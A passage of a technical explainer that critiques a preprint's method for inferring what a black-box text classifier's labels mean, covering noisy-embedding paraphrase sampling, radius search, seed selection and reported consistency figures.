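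One remedy is to have the language model write several kinds of sentence for each word, such as a statement, a question, a complaint and a request. This takes four times as many queries, but it would have found the refund requests in the walk. Another is to reserve part of the budget for subjects without any hits. By the earlier rule of about 3/p texts, 1,500 random queries give a 95% chance of finding a kind of message that makes up one in 500 of the source's texts. The investigator should also record each text's source, so that they can leave out one source, such as the harmful sentences, and see whether the pool's subjects change.

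Real text from the right setting may help more than any of these. In *Automated Named Entity Extraction for Tracking Censorship of Current Events*, Espinoza and Crandall proposed automatically extracting names from text and testing those, to keep up with censors whose targets change daily. For the shop, the investigator could take words and whole sentences from its help pages and public reviews, where "returns" and "money back" are probably common. This also assumes part of the answer, that the classifier deals with the shop's customers, but the investigator at least has a reason to believe it, having found the classifier on the shop's website.

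## Sampling new sentences around a known one

After collecting a pool of texts for label 1, the investigator tests how much each text can change before M returns a different label. Paraphrases from a language model give only a rough estimate, because the investigator can't tell it to change a sentence by a measured amount. Du and colleagues instead use the sampler, which lets the investigator set how much noise is added to a sentence's embedding.

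### From a sentence to a variant

Equation (4) in the preprint describes one draw:

$$x'=\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+\delta),\qquad x\sim\mathcal{U}(A_y),\quad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2 I)$$

The investigator picks a text x from label y's pool, with every text equally likely. The encoder splits x into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a list of numbers for each token. The investigator then adds noise δ, which has a separate random number with standard deviation α for each number in the lists. The decoder writes x' one token at a time, choosing each token using a weighted mix of the noisy lists, which it computes anew at each step (*cross-attention*). Du and colleagues picked an encoder-decoder model because models such as GPT have no cross-attention to an encoder, so they can't directly use an embedding from outside.

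For the message about the late parcel, the results might look like this (the sentences and noise levels are invented):

| Noise level α | New sentence | M returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Where's my package? It should have arrived on Monday." | 1 |
| 0.2 | "My order was supposed to come on Monday." | 1 |
| 0.4 | "The package never came." | 1 |
| 0.8 | "Is the shop open on Monday?" | 0 |

The wording changes even at α = 0, because the decoder is a paraphraser and rewords whatever it gets.

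Even a small α can add a lot of noise in total. With 12 tokens and 768 numbers per token, δ has 9,216 entries, so its typical length is √9,216 × α = 96α, and 95% of draws fall within about 1.4α of that length. Almost all samples therefore lie in a thin shell about 96α from the seed, and a test at one noise level gives no direct information about the space inside the shell.

Whether a distance of 96α is large depends on the length of the embedding, which the preprint doesn't give. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding. If the embedding had length 20, the cosine between the noisy embedding and the original would be about 0.90 at α = 0.1 and 0.38 at α = 0.5. A reported radius of 0.3 would be hard to interpret without knowing the embedding's length.

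The noise is also hard to compare with the distances between seeds, because Du and colleagues compare whole sentences by averaging their token lists into a single list of 768 numbers. Averaging over 12 tokens cancels most of the noise, so a shift of 96α in the full embedding moves the average by only about 8α. Two seeds could therefore have averages that are far apart but neighbourhoods that overlap in the full embedding, or the reverse.

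### Removing the paraphraser's prompt

The sampler is built on humarin's *chatgpt_paraphraser_on_T5_base*, a model that Vladimir Vorobev and Maxim Kuznetsov trained on paraphrases from ChatGPT. The underlying model, T5, can do several tasks, and a prefix before the input sentence selects the task. This version uses the prefix "paraphrase:".

Du and colleagues wanted a decoder that works from the sentence's embedding alone, without an instruction in words. They used *prefix tuning*, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains extra vectors that the model processes along with the sentence. These vectors are called virtual tokens because they take the place of tokens but don't correspond to any word. The encoder and decoder each have 20.

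The training uses the original model with its prompt as a teacher and the model with virtual tokens as a student. Equation (5) gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(T(\cdot\mid\pi(x)),\;T_{\text{prefix}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

π(x) is the sentence with "paraphrase:" in front, and 𝒟 is the set of training sentences. T and T_prefix are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each possible next token. CE is the *cross-entropy*, which is −Σ p ln q for teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q. Suppose the teacher gives "late" a probability of 0.7 and "delayed" 0.3. A student that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that matches the teacher exactly has 0.611, the lowest possible value. Training made two passes over the data in batches of 64 sentences, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment)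 of 0.0001.

The student therefore paraphrases at best as well as the teacher, which makes mistakes. One example on the model's page is a sentence about an album by the band Rammstein, mixed in Stockholm in October. One of the five paraphrases says the mixing took place "between October and September", and two others refer to the band as a man recording "his album". A changed date could easily affect the prediction of a classifier that has learned to recognise late parcels. The training texts were questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset and CNN news, so they probably included few customer complaints or jailbreak prompts.

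A more basic concern is that equation (5) contains no noise. The student is trained only on the embeddings of real sentences, but the sampler gives it embeddings with noise added. It may still write fluently when the noise is small, since language models usually produce fluent text even from odd inputs. But the training does not encourage small shifts in the embedding to produce small shifts in meaning, which the sampler needs to be useful.

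### The sampling radius

Equation (6) gives the sampling radius of a seed s as a formula:

$$\alpha(s,\eta)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\;\Big|\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2I)}\big[M(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(s)+\delta))=M(s)\big]\ge\eta\Big\}$$

Here η is the minimum share of new sentences that must keep the seed's label, and "sup" means the largest noise level that meets this requirement, or the limit those levels approach if there is no largest one. Du and colleagues give 0.7 as an example of η, which means up to 30% of the sentences at the edge of a seed's neighbourhood may have the wrong label.

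Nobody can calculate this probability exactly, so the preprint's Listing 1 estimates it by sampling and looks for the radius with a *binary search*, which halves the range of possible values at each step:

1. Encode the seed, decode it without noise, submit the result to M and store the label as the reference.
2. Set "low" and "high" to the smallest and largest noise levels under consideration.
3. Take the midpoint, generate m noisy sentences at that level, and find the share whose label matches the reference.
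4. If the share is at least η, move "low" up to the midpoint. Otherwise, move "high" down to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until "low" and "high" are at most 0.001 apart, and return "low".

For the parcel message, with α searched from 0 to 1, the share might be 0.58 at α = 0.5, which is too low, and then 0.93 at 0.25, 0.81 at 0.375 and 0.72 at 0.4375, which are all too high. The radius is then between 0.4375 and 0.5, and six more steps narrow it further.

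Equation (6) compares each new sentence's label with M(s), the label of the seed itself, while step 1 of the listing uses M(Dec(Enc(s))), the label of the seed's noise-free paraphrase. The two labels are usually the same. But if a seed in label 1's pool is "Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday." and the decoder turns it into "When will my parcel arrive?", M might return 0. The search would then measure how reliably the neighbours get label 0 and could give the seed a large radius. Submitting the original too, and dropping the seed if the two labels differ, prevents this with one extra query per seed.

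The search returns a number even when there is no sensible answer. If the share is below η at every level tested, the result is approximately the smallest level in the range. If every level passes, the result is just under the largest. The investigator should mark both kinds of result, since the second means only that the true radius is outside the range.

### What a radius costs and how accurate it is

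The preprint sets the precision at 0.001 but gives neither the search range nor the number of samples m. With a range of 1, reaching that precision takes ten halvings, since 1/2¹⁰ is just under 0.001. At 100 samples per step, one seed requires about 1,000 label queries. A seed's score depends partly on its radius, so the investigator needs a radius for every text in the pool. For the 324 late-parcel texts in the earlier example, that takes about 324,000 queries, or nine hours at ten queries per second, which the operator of a remote service would probably notice.

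The precision of 0.001 is also misleading. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error of an estimate from m samples is √(0.7 × 0.3 / m), which is 0.046 for 100 samples and 0.10 for 20. Suppose the share falls in a straight line from 1 at α = 0 to 0.5 at α = 1, so that the true radius is 0.6. An error of 0.046 in the share then shifts the radius by about 0.09. The search narrows the range to less than 0.09 in four steps, so the remaining six steps, which use 600 queries, mostly add digits that sampling error makes unreliable. Four steps with 250 samples each would use the same number of queries as the full search and reduce the standard error to 0.029.

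An early mistake is harder to repair because the search never returns to the half it discarded. If the true share at the first midpoint is 0.75, the search should move up, but it moves down about 10% of the time with 100 samples and 21% of the time with 20. If the share is at least 0.05 from the threshold at every step, the investigator needs roughly 560 samples per step, or 5,600 queries per seed, to be 95% confident that all ten steps go the right way.

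*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) studies the general form of this problem. Given a row of coins whose chances of heads never decrease from one coin to the next, the task is to find where the chance crosses a target. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they estimate the dose that kills half of a population, since the results are least clear near the answer. For a target of 50%, the algorithm starts with equal weight on every possible crossing point. It flips a coin near the middle of the weight, then increases the weight on the side the result favours and decreases it on the other. With a tolerance of 0.1, one flip multiplies the weights by about 1.2 and 0.8, so later flips can outweigh an unlucky result. In experiments with this tolerance, the algorithm needed fewer flips than binary search with repetition when there were at least 1,000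 coins. With a billion coins, binary search with repetition needed 2.3 times as many flips as the algorithm. Listing 1 distinguishes about 1,000 noise levels, so the saving here would probably be modest.

Both methods rely on the chances being in order. For the radius, this means that the share of sentences keeping the label must fall steadily as the noise grows. That is plausible for a rare label, because stronger noise leads to sentences about other things, but a default label can behave differently. "How long does delivery take?" gets label 0, and moderate noise may turn it into a complaint about a late delivery, which gets label 1. Still stronger noise may turn it into a sentence with no connection to the shop, which gets label 0 again. The shares below are invented:

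| Noise level α | Typical sentence | Share with label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | "How long will delivery take?" | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | "Why is delivery taking so long?" | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | "My delivery is taking far too long." | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | "The journey takes a long time." | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | "He was there for a long time." | 0.96 |

With a range from 0 to 1, the search first tests 0.5, moves down and ends with a radius between 0.1 and 0.25. With a range from 0 to 1.5, it first tests 0.75, moves up and, if the share stays high from there on, ends near 1.5. The radius would then be infinite under Equation (6), which has no upper limit. The smaller radius is the useful one because it shows that complaints are close by.

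A simple alternative is to test a fixed set of noise levels. Testing ten levels with 100 samples each uses the same 1,000 queries and lets the investigator see whether the share dips and recovers. This gives a coarser radius, but the error calculation shows that the extra precision of the finer one was mostly random error.

### The radius measures the decoder too

M labels the decoder's sentence, not the noisy embedding, so the radius depends on the decoder as well as on M. If the decoder wrote the same paraphrase of a seed whatever the noise, M would always give it the same label, and every seed would have the largest radius in the range, even one right next to the border between the labels.

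Decoders that ignore part of their input are a familiar problem in *variational autoencoders*, encoder-decoder models trained with noise in the embedding. *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016) reports a model with 50 numbers in its embedding, only about ten of which clearly carried information about the text by the end of training. Noise in the other forty would probably have changed the decoder's output little. T5 works differently and has far more numbers per sentence, so Du and colleagues' decoder may not have the same problem, but this needs to be checked.

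The opposite failure is a decoder that breaks down under slight noise and writes muddled or generic sentences. The radius then depends on how M labels those sentences. It is large if the seed has M's default label and small if the seed has a rare label, but we learn little about the seed's meaning in either case. Comparing radii between labels could therefore make label 0 look like a broad, stable concept and label 1 like a fragile one, only because the decoder broke down.

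The investigator can check for these problems with few additional queries. Decoding uses no label queries, so they can generate a hundred sentences at each noise level and count the distinct ones before querying M. If there are only five, M's hundred labels will cover only five sentences. They can also submit the same sentences to several unrelated classifiers. If a seed has a large radius for a spam filter, an emotion classifier and the shop's M, the sentences sampled around it probably barely change. Du and colleagues had five known classifiers to test this way, but they report no such comparison.

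### Noise on images and guaranteed radii

Adding noise and counting labels is also the basis of *randomized smoothing*, a defence against small, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier misclassify it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise to the pixels, with the same standard deviation σ for every image. The "smoothed" classifier outputs the label that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of an image.

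They proved that this majority label can't change within a certain distance of the image. If there are two labels and the more common one has a probability of at least p, the distance is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.7, R is 0.52σ. The proof works for any function at all, which makes it possible to apply it to the sampler by treating the decoder and M together as one classifier of embeddings. If at least 70% of the sentences around a seed get label 1 at noise level α, then label 1 also remains the majority label around every embedding within 0.52α of the seed's.

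That guarantee holds only within a very small distance. For a sentence of 12 tokens, the typical noise has length 96α, about 180 times that distance. The guarantee also covers only the majority label, so a single sentence within the distance may still get label 0. The theorem therefore doesn't show that M always returns the same label within the sampling radius, and Du and colleagues don't claim that it does.

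The statistics carry over better. Instead of using the observed share directly, Cohen and colleagues calculate a lower limit that the true share exceeds with high confidence, and they give no radius if this limit is one half or less. Listing 1 accepts a noise level if at least 70 of 100 sentences keep the label, although the true share could then be as low as 0.62 at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident that the true share is at least 0.7, the investigator needs 78 of the 100 to keep the label.

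Their standard requires many more queries. They used 100 noisy copies to guess an image's majority label and another 100,000 to calculate its radius, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. For our pool of 324 texts, that would take over 32 million queries at a single noise level, which is feasible when the classifier runs on the researcher's own computer but not through someone else's website.

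Cohen and colleagues also trained their classifier on noisy images, since a classifier trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones. In the sampler, M doesn't need this training because it always gets an ordinary sentence. The decoder has to handle the noise instead, but Du and colleagues trained it without noise.

### Sampling to explain one prediction

An earlier method for text, xSPELLS, also samples around an embedding, but it does so to explain why a classifier gave one short text its label (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020, *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*). It uses a variational autoencoder that turns the whole text into a single list of 500 numbers.

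xSPELLS generates 600 random points in the embedding space and keeps the 200 closest to the text. It decodes them, gets a label for each resulting sentence, and trains a *decision tree*, a set of yes-or-no tests on the 500 numbers, to predict those labels. With the help of the tree, it selects up to five nearby sentences that have the same label and five that have a different one. A user who wants to know why a film review counts as negative can then read both groups side by side.

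Label forensics could make more use of the sentences that change label. Listing 1 counts them and then ignores them, although they are some of the most informative sentences an investigator can get. If "My parcel is due on Monday" gets a 0 and "My parcel was due on Monday" gets a 1, the investigator learns more about label 1 from that difference than from ten more complaints.

xSPELLS, like Listing 1, uses the decoded original as a reference when it divides the neighbours by label. Lampridis and colleagues add a safeguard, however. If the tree predicts a different label for the original text from the one the classifier gave it, the method starts again with new neighbours. They report that this never happened in their experiments.

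The tree agreed with the classifier on 97% to 98% of the decoded neighbours, compared with 62% to 92% for LIME, which makes variants by deleting words. But this figure only measures agreement on the sentences the decoder wrote, and some of those were poor. For a review that called a director's debut forgettable, one decoded neighbour was "It has ever under trash without to a familiar". The autoencoder for these reviews was trained on about 2,000 texts. Using word counts that gave rarer words more weight, the average cosine distance between an original and its reconstruction was 0.59, where 1 would mean no words in common. Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge that the method's performance depends strictly on the autoencoder.

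T5 almost certainly writes better sentences than the older model, but the older model's training discourages "dead zones", areas of the embedding space from which the decoder can't produce sensible text. Prefix tuning doesn't discourage them, and T5's fluency makes them harder to spot.

### How well the sampler did

Du and colleagues tested the sampler on the seeds they had selected for their five classifiers:

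| Classifier | BERTScore | Label consistency | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.94 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Spam | 0.93 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Jailbreak | 0.93 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 100% | 0.16 |

*BERTScore* measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. It matches each token in one sentence with the most similar token in the other, by the cosine between their embeddings, and averages the results in both directions. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Unadjusted scores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, so 0.93 is hard to judge without a comparison with random pairs, which the preprint doesn't provide. Two sentences can also score high despite an important difference. For example, "My parcel arrived on time" and "My parcel arrived late" share most of their tokens but should get different labels from the shop's classifier.

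*BLEU* measures how many short word sequences two texts share. *Self-BLEU* uses it to compare each sentence in a generated set with the others, so low values mean varied wording. Du and colleagues introduce Self-BLEU this way, but in their results they describe low values as divergence from the seed's original phrasing, which is a different measurement. If the sampler wrote "Where's my package?" a hundred times, the overlap with the seed would be small, but the Self-BLEU would be 1.

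The label consistency of 100% is hard to interpret because the preprint doesn't state the noise level for this test. The noise can't simply have been set to each seed's full radius at η = 0.7, because about 70% of the sentences should then keep the label, unless the radius had reached the top of the search range. Probably the noise was weaker, η was higher, or the decoder hardly responded to the noise. The test also used seeds selected partly for their large radius, so other texts in the pool would probably do worse. The preprint's lower headline figure comes from a different test, on samples from each label's whole region.

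Even the varied wording may not come from the noise. The settings on humarin's page make the paraphraser write five versions at once and penalize similarity between them, and its five rewordings of a question about New York all differ without any noise. Du and colleagues don't say whether they kept these settings. Running the sampler on the same seeds with α = 0 would show whether the noise makes a difference. If the three scores stayed the same, the table would be evidence of a good paraphraser but not of how far a label extends around a seed.

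## Choosing the seed set

A candidate pool can contain hundreds of texts, many of them rewordings of one another. The investigator needs a set of K seeds that is short enough to read but still represents the whole label. Du and colleagues give each text s in label y's pool a score, defined in their equation (7):

$$R(s)=\alpha(s,\eta)+\lambda\cos(z,c_y)+\gamma\Big(1-\max_{\tilde y\neq y}\cos(z,c_{\tilde y})\Big)$$

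The first term is the sampling radius, so a text scores higher if the sentences around it keep their label under stronger noise. The second term is the similarity between z, the text's embedding averaged over its tokens, and c_y, the label's *centroid*, which is the average of all the embeddings in the label's pool after scaling each one to length 1. The third term measures separation from the other labels and equals 1 minus the text's similarity to the most similar of their centroids. The weights λ and γ can't be negative, and this λ is unrelated to the one in objective (2).

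For the shop's classifier, the separation term lowers the score of a label 1 text that resembles a product question, which helps remove doubtful examples. The term works less well when the labels form a scale. With ratings from one to five, a typical 2 lies between the 1s and the 3s, but the term gives higher scores to seeds that resemble neither, even though the investigator most needs to see the boundary between 2 and 3.

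### Adding up separate scores

Equation (8) selects the K texts with the largest total score:

$$S_y^{\star}=\arg\max_{|S_y|=K}\sum_{s\in S_y}R(s)$$

Suppose a set contains a text s but leaves out a text t with a higher score. Replacing s with t raises the total by R(t) − R(s), because the other seeds' scores don't change. The best set therefore consists of the K highest-scoring texts.

Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of additive value *modular* and contrasts it with the value of coffee and tea in the morning. Someone who has had coffee gets less from the tea, so the two together are worth less than the sum of their values. Similarly, a second message about the same late parcel adds less than the first, but equation (8) counts it at its full score.

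The preprint's abstract describes an iterative procedure that maximises label consistency and coverage together. The equations only rank the texts, since sorting them by score solves (8) and no term in (7) depends on which other seeds are in the set. The code may do more.

Here is an invented pool of three messages, with both weights set to 1:

| Message | Radius | Centroid similarity | Separation | R(s) |
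|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday." | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| B: "My parcel should have come on Monday." | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| C: "I want my money back for the broken lamp." | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.6 |

A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. With K = 2, equation (8) selects A and B, which together score 3.9, and leaves out C, the refund request, even though C has the largest radius.

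A *facility-location* rule gives a different answer. The name comes from choosing sites for shops or warehouses, where each customer uses the most suitable one. For seeds, each text in the pool counts its similarity to its nearest seed, and the value of the set S is the sum:

$$f(S)=\sum_{i\in A_y}\max_{j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

If A and B are the seeds, each has similarity 1 to itself and C has similarity 0.2 to its nearest seed, so the value is 2.2. If A and C are the seeds, B has similarity 0.95 to A, so the value is 2.95.

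| Seeds | Total R(s) | Spread | Facility-location value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.9 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| A and C | 3.6 | 0.80 | 2.95 |
| B and C | 3.5 | 0.80 | 2.95 |

A and B tie as the second seed's partner under facility location because it doesn't use the scores. R(s) could break the tie in favour of A.

### Typical seeds or a wide spread

Near-duplicates raise each other's scores in equation (7). Since c_y is an average of embeddings of length 1, a text's cosine with c_y is proportional to its average similarity to all the texts in the pool. Adding ten more paraphrases of A to the example raises A's centroid similarity from 0.90 to 0.97 and lowers C's from 0.59 to 0.28, although nothing about M or refund requests has changed. Any bias in how the investigator collected the pool therefore also affects the choice of seeds.

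Centroid similarity also works directly against spread, which objective (2) rewards. If all K seeds have a cosine of at least t with the centroid, the sum of their scaled embeddings has a length of at least Kt. The squared length of that sum equals K plus twice the sum of all the pairwise cosines, so

$$\text{spread}\le\frac{K(1-t^2)}{K-1}$$

Ten seeds that each have a centroid similarity of 0.9 or more have a spread of at most 0.21. A set covering both late parcels and refunds would probably have a larger spread.

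The radius doesn't match objective (2) well either. At a seed's full radius, roughly a fraction η of the sampled sentences keep the label, whatever the radius's size. If the investigator samples every seed at its full radius, the probability in objective (2) is therefore close to η for nearly any set, and differences in the objective come mainly from the spread. A large radius then adds almost nothing to the objective, although it is one of the three things that R(s) rewards.

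The centroid terms have one advantage over objective (2), which selected the stray recipe when its λ was too large. The recipe is far from the centroid of label 1, so R(s) would probably rank it low.

Maximising spread also tends to put several near-duplicates at each end of a range and nothing in the middle, a weakness the recipe example didn't show. With four seeds on a line from 0 to 1, placing them at 0, 0.05, 0.95 and 1 gives an average pairwise distance of 0.65, while spacing them evenly gives only 0.56. Even a perfect solution to objective (2) might therefore not cover the label.

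### Adding distances to the scores

The smallest fix to equation (8) is to choose seeds one at a time and subtract a penalty for similarity to the seeds already chosen. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, describe a similar rule from document search called *maximal marginal relevance*. It weighs a document's relevance against its greatest similarity to any document already on the list. If the penalty in the example is 0.5 times that similarity, choosing A as the first seed lowers B's score from 1.9 to 1.43 but C's only to 1.5, so C becomes the second seed.

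Borodin and colleagues study the problem of maximising a set's quality plus μ times the sum of its pairwise distances. When K is fixed, objective (2) has this form. At each step, their greedy algorithm adds the text that maximises the sum of half its own score and μ times its total distance to the current seeds. They proved that the resulting set always has at least half the value of the best possible set.

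In the example, A and C are the best pair when μ is above 0.4, but the greedy algorithm selects them when μ is above 0.2 because it halves the scores. At μ = 0.3, its choice is worth 3.84 and the best pair, A and B, is worth 3.915. This gap is much smaller than the guarantee allows, and for this purpose the greedy choice is arguably better.

The proof assumes that distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One minus the cosine violates it. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the third is 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only 0.59. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Semi-metric Spaces* (2015) extends the result to such distances, but the guarantee weakens from 1/2 of the best value to 1/(2α), where α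 measures how badly the inequality fails. For one minus the cosine, α is 2, so the guarantee is 1/4 of the best value. Using the angle itself as the distance avoids the problem.

### Covering the pool with balls

Spread measures distances between seeds, but coverage depends on the texts that are not seeds. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, choose examples of each class so that a person who sees only those examples would have a good sense of the full data. They place a ball of radius ε around each possible example, and the ball covers every text within that distance. For label forensics, the algorithm would be:

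1. Put the pools of all the labels together and choose ε and a fixed cost per seed.
2. For each text, count the texts with the same label that its ball would newly cover. Subtract the number of texts with other labels in the ball, and subtract the cost.
3. Add the text with the highest result to the seeds of its label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no text has a positive result.

In the three-message example, let ε be a cosine distance of 0.1 and let the penalty for each selected message be 0.5. A's ball covers A and B, so selecting A gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Selecting C then adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. B would cover nothing new, so the algorithm stops with A and C. This also determines K, which the investigator has to choose in equation (8).

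Bien and Tibshirani tested the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. The first example it selected was a 1 whose ball covered 986 images of 1s and only four of other digits. In their most accurate solution, it kept seven of the 1,005 images of 1s but 493 of the 1,194 images of 0s, because people write 0s in more varied ways. An investigator needs this behaviour for a label like the shop's, where a narrow topic should take few seeds however many texts it has. But the test used images and a distance designed for handwriting, so the counts could be less sensible with a general text embedding.

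Bien and Tibshirani prefer the same ε for every ball, because a region with a single label can still contain variety that the examples should show. Using each seed's sampling radius as the radius of its ball would be similar to an earlier method they discuss, which uses a large ball wherever a large region contains only one class. In the shop, one stable complaint with a huge ball could hide the difference between late parcels and refunds. The sampling radius also isn't on the same scale as distances between averaged embeddings.

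### K-medoids and facility location

If the investigator wants a fixed number of seeds, *k-medoids* is a common choice. It looks for the K texts that minimise the total distance from every text in the pool to its nearest seed. A simple version works as follows:

1. Start with any K texts as seeds.
2. Assign every text to its nearest seed.
3. In each group, make the text with the smallest total distance to the others the new seed.
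4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the seeds stop changing.

The result can depend on the starting texts, so running the procedure several times and keeping the best result can help. Unlike k-means, which uses averages as centres, k-medoids always returns real texts that M has labelled.

In their 2023 method, Zhang and colleagues used k-medoids to form groups, then kept only the highest-scoring one. When a label has several parts, an investigator should instead keep a seed from every group.

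When similarity is one minus distance, minimising the total distance is the same as maximising the facility-location value. In the example, A and C leave a total distance of 0.05, which is 3 − 2.95. The greedy algorithm for facility location has a guarantee that simple k-medoids lacks:

1. Start with no seeds.
2. For each remaining text, calculate how much adding it would raise f(S).
3. Add the text with the largest gain.
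4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K seeds.

*A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025) gives a proof that the result's value is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The function must be zero for the empty set, never negative, *monotone* (adding a seed never lowers the value) and *submodular* (a seed's gain never grows as the set gets larger).

The proof compares the greedy set with the best set of K seeds. Adding those K seeds to the current set would close the gap to the best value. Because gains don't grow as the set gets larger, at least one of the K seeds would close at least 1/K of the gap on its own, and the greedy step gains at least as much. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/K of the gap, and after K steps at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e.

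Cosines can be negative, which violates the conditions. An investigator can replace negative values with zero, or use a similarity that is always positive. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ), where a smaller γ makes similarity fall off faster with distance.

The guarantee does not ensure that the seeds represent every part of a label. For example, a pool might contain 54 late-parcel messages and six refund requests, with similarities of 0.95 within each group and 0.2 between them. One seed from each group gives the best value, 57.1. Two late-parcel seeds give 52.6, which is 92% of the best value and far above the guaranteed 63%, even though they leave out refund requests. The greedy algorithm does pick a refund request here, because after one late-parcel seed, a refund seed adds 4.55 and a second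 late-parcel seed adds only 0.05.

That outcome depends on the late-parcel messages being nearly identical. *MILO* (2023), a paper on choosing training data, claims that selecting one text from each cluster is enough to maximise facility location, and that this prevents extra selections from dense regions. But if the late-parcel messages varied more, and a second seed brought all 54 closer by an average of 0.1, that seed would add 5.4, more than the refund seed would.

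The investigator can reduce this effect by changing which texts the seeds must represent. *Submodlib* (2022), a paper on a software library for these functions, notes that these texts can differ from the texts available as seeds. The investigator could choose seeds from the whole pool but sum only over the original texts, before paraphrasing, so that thirty rewordings of one complaint count once. Summing over a sample of real customer messages that M labels 1 would be better still.

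### How many seeds and which weights

The preprint's implementation details don't give values for K, λ or γ, which matter a great deal in equation (8). For example, if all 54 late-parcel messages score above the six refund requests, the first refund request appears only when K reaches 55.

Facility location doesn't determine K either, since adding a seed never lowers the value. The greedy gains give some guidance because they never increase as seeds are added. With one seed from each group in the pool of 60, any third seed adds only 0.05, so the investigator can reasonably stop at two. In real pools, the gains usually shrink more gradually, so it makes sense to try several values of K and check whether a larger set introduces a new subject.

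The weights in R(s) are harder to set because a radius isn't on the same scale as a cosine. In the three-message example, reducing both weights from 1 to 0.3 gives A a score of 0.88, B 0.79 and C 0.83, so A and C become the top two. This works only because C happens to have a large radius. One could replace each term with its rank within the pool, but R(s) still wouldn't penalize near-duplicates.

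Choosing seeds before measuring radii would also avoid most of the roughly 324,000 label queries needed to measure R(s) for a pool of 324 texts. K-medoids and facility location use only embeddings and labels the investigator already has. After choosing ten groups this way, the investigator could measure the radii of three central texts in each group and keep the most stable of the three. This would take about 30,000 queries.

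### Seeds that are unusual but valid

All these methods can fail to distinguish a lone refund request from a stray recipe. Both are far from the other texts in the pool, so centroid similarity ranks both low and selecting for a wide spread favours both. With ball covering, the decision depends on the penalty per seed. If the penalty is above 1, a text whose ball covers only itself never becomes a seed. When Bien and Tibshirani used a very low penalty on the digits, 2,914 of the 3,372 selected examples covered only themselves.

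Before deciding whether the isolated text needs a seed, the investigator can write twenty messages on the same subject, such as refund requests for different products, and submit them to M. If M returns 1 for nearly all of them, the text represents a real part of the label and needs a seed. If M returns 0 for most, M probably labeled the original 1 by accident, because it lies near the decision boundary.

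The recipe might also pass this test, since M could label many recipes 1. Whether the recipe then belongs to the concept depends on the range of inputs, so the investigator should list such seeds separately, with the reason for doubting them.

### What an ablation would have to compare

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. Du and colleagues report no ablation of the seed score, so their results don't show whether selecting seeds by R(s) gives better seeds than drawing them at random from the pool.

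A useful ablation would hold the pools, the sampler and K fixed and change only the selection rule. It should compare random seeds, each term of R(s) alone, the full score, k-medoids, facility location and covering with balls. It should also record how many label queries each rule uses, since a rule that needs a radius for every text ought to outperform one that doesn't. Repeating the random draws would show how much the results vary by chance. The comparison should measure both label consistency and coverage on texts not used in the selection, because a set of near-duplicates can have very high label consistency but poor coverage.

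The test also needs labels with known parts. One way to make them is to merge two of the emotion classifier's outputs, such as anger and joy, into a single label. The experimenter can then vary the two emotions' shares of the pool from half and half to 95% and 5%. If equation (8) returned only angry sentences from the uneven pool while facility location returned both kinds, equation (8)'s lack of a penalty for near-duplicates would be a practical fault. If both rules found both emotions, the simpler ranking in equation (8) might be good enough.

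## Measuring consistency and coverage

Once the investigator has a seed set, they can measure consistency, which is how often M gives the intended label to new sentences from the recovered region, and coverage, which is how much of the label the region reaches. Du and colleagues measured consistency. For each of their 18 labels, they sampled 100 embeddings from the label's region, decoded them into sentences and counted how many got the intended label.

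| Classifier | Label consistency of each label (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 86, 93, 95, 93, 88, 91, 92 | 91.1 |
| Sentiment | 93, 86, 82, 89, 83 | 86.6 |
| Spam | 99, 93 | 96.0 |
| Jailbreak | 100, 84 | 92.0 |
| Toxicity | 100, 91 | 95.5 |

The headline figure of 92.24% is the mean of the five classifiers' averages. This weights the classifiers equally, so each of the two spam labels counts 3.5 times as much as each of the seven emotion labels. The mean over the 18 labels is 91.0%.

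### How far to trust 100 sentences

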